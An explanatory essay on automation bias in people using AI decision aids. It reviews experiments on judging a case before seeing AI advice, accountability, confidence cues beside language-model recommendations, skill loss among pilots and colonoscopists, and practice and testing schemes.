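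The AI recommends treating a heart attack. The doctor can now check whether a heart attack would explain the unequal pressures, and it would not. The doctor finds that the AI had received the heart trace and blood tests but not the blood pressure readings from both arms, so the doctor keeps the first judgment and orders the scan. A doctor who had read the AI's answer first might have seen that the heart trace fitted it and stopped there.

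The routine should also help when the doctor is wrong. If the doctor had written "heart attack" and the AI had suggested a torn aorta because of the unequal pressures, the doctor should change the answer and note that the pressures were the reason. Sometimes the doctor's only reason for changing the answer would be that the AI disagreed, and the note should say so. That can be a good reason if the AI is known to be more accurate than doctors on such questions. The hospital could use the notes to count how often its doctors changed their answers for that reason alone, and how often they were right to do so.

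### Two experiments

Doctors already used checklists, diagnostic time-outs and similar devices to make themselves think when deciding. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) brought the idea into AI research in *To Trust or to Think*, although they cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they judged the case before seeing an AI's recommendation.

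The study's 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

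In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested more directly whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing advice. The participants were 240 education students at a Chinese university, 218 of whom Yan included in the main analysis. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a rationale for each. Half of the AI recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, for example, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, based on the inference that this pupil was not engaged. One group answered before seeing the recommendation, and another saw it first.

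The table shows the share of correct answers in both experiments. For the meals, it covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove, and the approximate figures are calculated from the published averages.

| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Meals, no AI | 49% | About 40% |
| Meals, suggestion shown at once | 8% | About 72% |
| Meals, forcing designs | 27% | About 67% |
| Classrooms, recommendation first | 37.3% | 66.2% |
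| Classrooms, own judgment first | 53.5% | 65.2% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed (57% compared with 56%). The designs apparently lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, and it was right three times as often as it was wrong. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than waiting 30 seconds.

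The classroom experiment gives better support for judging first. Students who judged first copied a misleading recommendation completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for students who saw the recommendation first. With misleading advice, the judge-first group was about as accurate as a third group without AI, while the recommendation-first group was less accurate than the group without AI. However, the two AI groups differed in more than the order, because only the recommendation-first students were prompted to reread the scenario and reconsider.

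The stakes were also far lower than in a hospital, since the students chose from lists and their mistakes harmed no pupils. A doctor with a real patient might think harder from the start, in which case the routine would help less. Or the doctor might be more afraid to contradict the hospital's system.

In both experiments the AI always offered an answer, so neither tested omission errors. Judging first ought to help with those, because a radiologist who searches the whole image before seeing the software's marks will have searched the places it leaves unmarked. Neither experiment tested the written explanation of changes. Yan only proposes that teacher-training programmes try it.

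### Time, and clinging to a wrong first answer

A radiologist who reads 80 X-rays a day and spends 30 seconds recording a first judgment on each needs an extra 40 minutes a day. A hospital could limit this step to the cases where an error would do the most harm. For a dispatcher handling a call about a suspected cardiac arrest, even 30 seconds may be too long.

Staff may also dislike the routine. In the meal experiment, the more people liked and trusted their version of the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose a design by satisfaction survey could therefore end up with the least protective one. The benefit was also uneven. On the complete task of removing and replacing an ingredient, the forcing designs raised accuracy with wrong advice from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, a rise that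 could be due to chance.

People who commit to an answer before seeing advice may defend it even when the advice is good. Yan found that judging first did not significantly reduce accuracy when the advice was right, but the study could easily have missed a reduction. Adjusted for the students' earlier performance, the odds of a correct answer were about 18% lower for those who judged first (95% confidence interval from 40% lower to 13% higher).

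When the AI is usually right, even a small loss of accuracy on the cases it gets right matters. Suppose judging first raises accuracy by 16 percentage points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by one point when the advice is right. Judging first will raise overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 94% of the time. With a four-point loss, that limit falls to 80%. Above the limit, judging first is worthwhile only where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. Doctors might find it easier to change their minds if they recorded several possible diagnoses with rough probabilities instead of a single answer.

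Judging first does not remove the AI's influence either. In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists who had already made their own estimates still moved toward the AI's numbers. But they had made those estimates two weeks earlier and probably no longer remembered them.

### Holding people accountable

People who have to explain a change of answer expect to justify it to someone. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how that expectation affects students using an automated aid. They made some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions, and both groups made fewer errors than students who were not accountable. Wilkins (2019) reports in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that both omission and commission errors fell. Students accountable for their overall performance have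 a reason to keep watching the gauges even when the aid gives no alert. When Skitka instead explained automation errors to students, only commission errors fell.

Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect, and doctors probably resemble those pilots more than they resemble students. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who already felt accountable for how they used automation made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people feel more accountable.

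Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation, and points out that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. In both studies, the researcher was present as an authority figure, so Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game without one. Half were told beforehand that they would be interviewed after the game, and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, all of them scores or choices in the game. But people who believe that nobody is recording what they do may try less hard than usual, so the comparison probably exaggerates what accountability adds to ordinary work.

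*Do the Right Thing*, a study of how people in business weigh research against their own judgment, found that accountability had the side effect of making people more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. Wilkins cites a review of experiments that didn't involve automation. The review concluded that accountability works best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know the views of the people they will answer to. A doctor who has to justify an override to the manager who bought the software knows the manager's view, and may find it easier to agree with the software.

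### Cues beside the advice

An on-screen cue takes much less time than a routine. An earlier trial by Qazi's team showed that wrong ChatGPT advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The team then tested two cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and colour for each recommendation.

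Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated how likely the recommendation was to be right, and the average determined the colour:

- **Red** meant that the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- **Orange** meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- **Green** meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight, large or in between. If the whole gain came from the three patients with flawed recommendations, the gain for those patients was about 15 points. The trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from the colours and how much from the accuracy figure. The colours are probably more useful, because they single out particular recommendations.

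The trial did not include a group that judged first, so it cannot show which method works better. Judging first helps only if the doctor can assess the case, so a junior doctor who has no idea what is wrong with a patient gains little from writing down a guess. That doctor might still benefit from a cue such as a red light, but only if whatever produces the cue can recognise bad advice. A hospital could also combine the two methods by showing the advice and its colour only after the doctor has recorded a judgment.

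### When the cue is wrong

A cue that flags likely errors is itself advice, and doctors can defer to it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the cue turns red for 80 of these and for 90 of the 900 correct ones. Without the cue, doctors catch 40 of the 100 errors. With it, they catch 60 of the 80 errors marked red, but they check unmarked recommendations less carefully and catch only two of the other 20 errors.

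Doctors now catch 62 errors instead of 40. But when the cue misses an error, the chance that a doctor catches it has fallen from 40% to 10%. The cue also shows a red light on 90 correct recommendations. If doctors reject 30 that they would otherwise have accepted, they add 30 errors, more than the 22 the cue helped them avoid.

The colours may work less well in a hospital than they did in the trial. The researchers planted the trial's errors, and a model may be better at detecting errors that someone else has inserted than ones it would make itself. GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations generated by ChatGPT-5.1, and the other two models may make some of the same mistakes. Green lights could then appear on the errors that doctors most need to catch.

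The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six patients, so it doesn't show how physicians fared when a colour was misleading. The registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* kept a safety warning on the screen even beside a green light, and included a comparison of the cue's effect across colours. A more direct test would deliberately mark some wrong recommendations green and compare physicians who saw them with physicians who saw the same recommendations without a colour.

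### Why explanations can increase overreliance

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people don't study every explanation an AI system gives, because doing so takes effort. In their view, people instead form a general impression of how competent the system is, and the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression. Explanations may therefore fail to reduce overreliance, even though a user who studied them should be able to tell when the system's reasons are bad. The researchers' own experiment couldn't test this because everyone who had the AI also saw its explanations, so the argument rests on earlier studies.

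In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and showed only some of them which features had influenced its answer. These explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent gave up a right answer for wrong advice less often, other things being equal. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both of these attitudes went with giving up right answers more often. Matschak and colleagues measured the attitudes without varying them, so this is weaker evidence that the attitudes caused overreliance than a randomised comparison would be.

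An explanation can also be true but misleading. In the chest-pain example, the AI could have explained that the heart trace showed the pattern of a heart attack, and the doctor could have checked the trace and confirmed this. But the mistake came from the missing blood pressure readings, which an explanation of what the AI had used would not have mentioned.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost skill

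Checking advice requires a skill that the machine may be taking away. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, but they still expect the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.
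2. Skills fade without use, and an operator who only monitors rarely uses them.
3. The operator has to take over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than normal work.
4. So the most reliable systems, which give operators the least practice, may need the greatest investment in training them.

Bainbridge added that the operators of her day had learned by controlling plants manually, and that later generations might not have that experience. A radiologist who has used AI since the first day of training would be in that position. Her argument applies to decision aids as long as someone is supposed to notice when the advice is wrong. It doesn't show that every skill is worth preserving, since the effort of practice may outweigh its benefit if failures are rare and harmless.

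### Pilots' hands and pilots' thinking

*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a 2016 report by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, examined how well American airlines maintained pilots' skills. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time in flight. Of the nine randomly chosen airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots relied on the autopilot, and two discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions. None of the simulator programmes the auditors reviewed stated how long pilots had to practise flying by hand, and only five of 19 training plans specifically mentioned monitoring.

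The audit summarises a 2010 study by the Flight Safety Foundation, in which 30 experienced airline pilots flew with only the basic instruments that would remain if the automation failed. They needed a 4 on a five-point scale to meet the FAA's standard, but their average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns. Yet 80% of them said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. A single test can't show how far their skill had declined, but it suggests that pilots' opinions of their own flying are unreliable.

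Thinking skills may fade more than hand skills. In a 2014 NASA study, pilots flying without automation had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but they sometimes struggled to track their position or recognise that an instrument had failed. For decision aids, losing thinking skills matters more than losing hand skills, because a doctor judging an AI's diagnosis must also keep track of the situation and notice when something doesn't fit.

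### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that after AI came into routine use, this share fell by about a fifth in examinations done without AI, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

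Sánchez treats the result as a reason to investigate, because other factors could explain a before-and-after difference. If doctors used the AI for patients at higher risk, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have been busier in the later period. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months, then compare everyone's performance without it.

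If the loss is real, it has to be weighed against what the AI adds when it is in use. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If detection rises by nine points with the AI and falls by six without it, a hospital would find adenomas in more patients overall by using the AI in more than 40% of examinations. This calculation may be too favourable to the AI, because doctors who have lost skill may also overlook more of what it misses.

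### Unaided practice, rotation and testing

The simplest protection against losing skill is to do some of the work without the machine. Bainbridge suggested that operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. In 2014, Airbus announced that training for its A350 airliner would begin with a simulator session flown by hand. Practice generally maintains skills, and the studies reviewed in the audit agree that pilots could benefit from more manual flying. But the audit did not compare airlines offering different amounts of practice, so it cannot show how much is enough.

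The colonoscopy study suggests that a little practice without AI may not be enough to maintain skill. The doctors were evidently still performing some examinations without AI, and detection fell in those examinations.

Judging first gives people unaided practice on every case, which may be its most useful side effect. Yan invited the students back two weeks later for six new scenarios without AI. Those who had judged first got 47.2% right, those who had seen the recommendations first got 40.8%, and those who had never had the AI got 45.2%. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance, and 12 scenarios are too few to produce much loss of skill. The experiment would be worth repeating over a year of real work.

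Under rotation, people alternate between posts or periods with the aid and without it. This gives them longer practice than an occasional exercise and includes the pressures of real work. The case for it rests on general evidence about practice, and neither the audit nor the colonoscopy study tested a rotation schedule. Rotation can also lead to missed diagnoses. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by nine percentage points, then for every 100 patients examined on a doctor's AI-free days, about nine will leave with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with the AI. Practising on a simulator, with stored images and known answers, would avoid this, though people may concentrate harder on a test than on their twentieth patient of the day.

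Regular testing reveals a loss of skill that people may not notice in themselves. US airlines test their pilots regularly, but the FAA's requirements allowed varying levels of automation during the tests. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots turned on the autopilot as soon as they could during evaluations, to reduce the chance of error. A pilot could therefore pass without showing much ability to fly by hand. The FAA's new training rule, which airlines had to follow by 2019, required training and testing in manually flown departures and arrivals.

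A test can also be too predictable. The audit cites a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced emergencies both in the scripted form common in airline training and in less predictable circumstances. The study concluded that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. A test for doctors in which every case contains a rare disease would have the same weakness. It is better to mix in ordinary cases, and to include some cases with errors planted in the advice to test whether the doctor can still catch them.

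Detecting one person's decline from ordinary work records is slow. By the sample-size formula used for the training trials, a hospital would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 825 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. Few doctors who normally use AI would perform that many without it in a year. Testing the doctor on recorded colonoscopies would be faster, because the examiner could choose recordings with adenomas known to be easy to miss.
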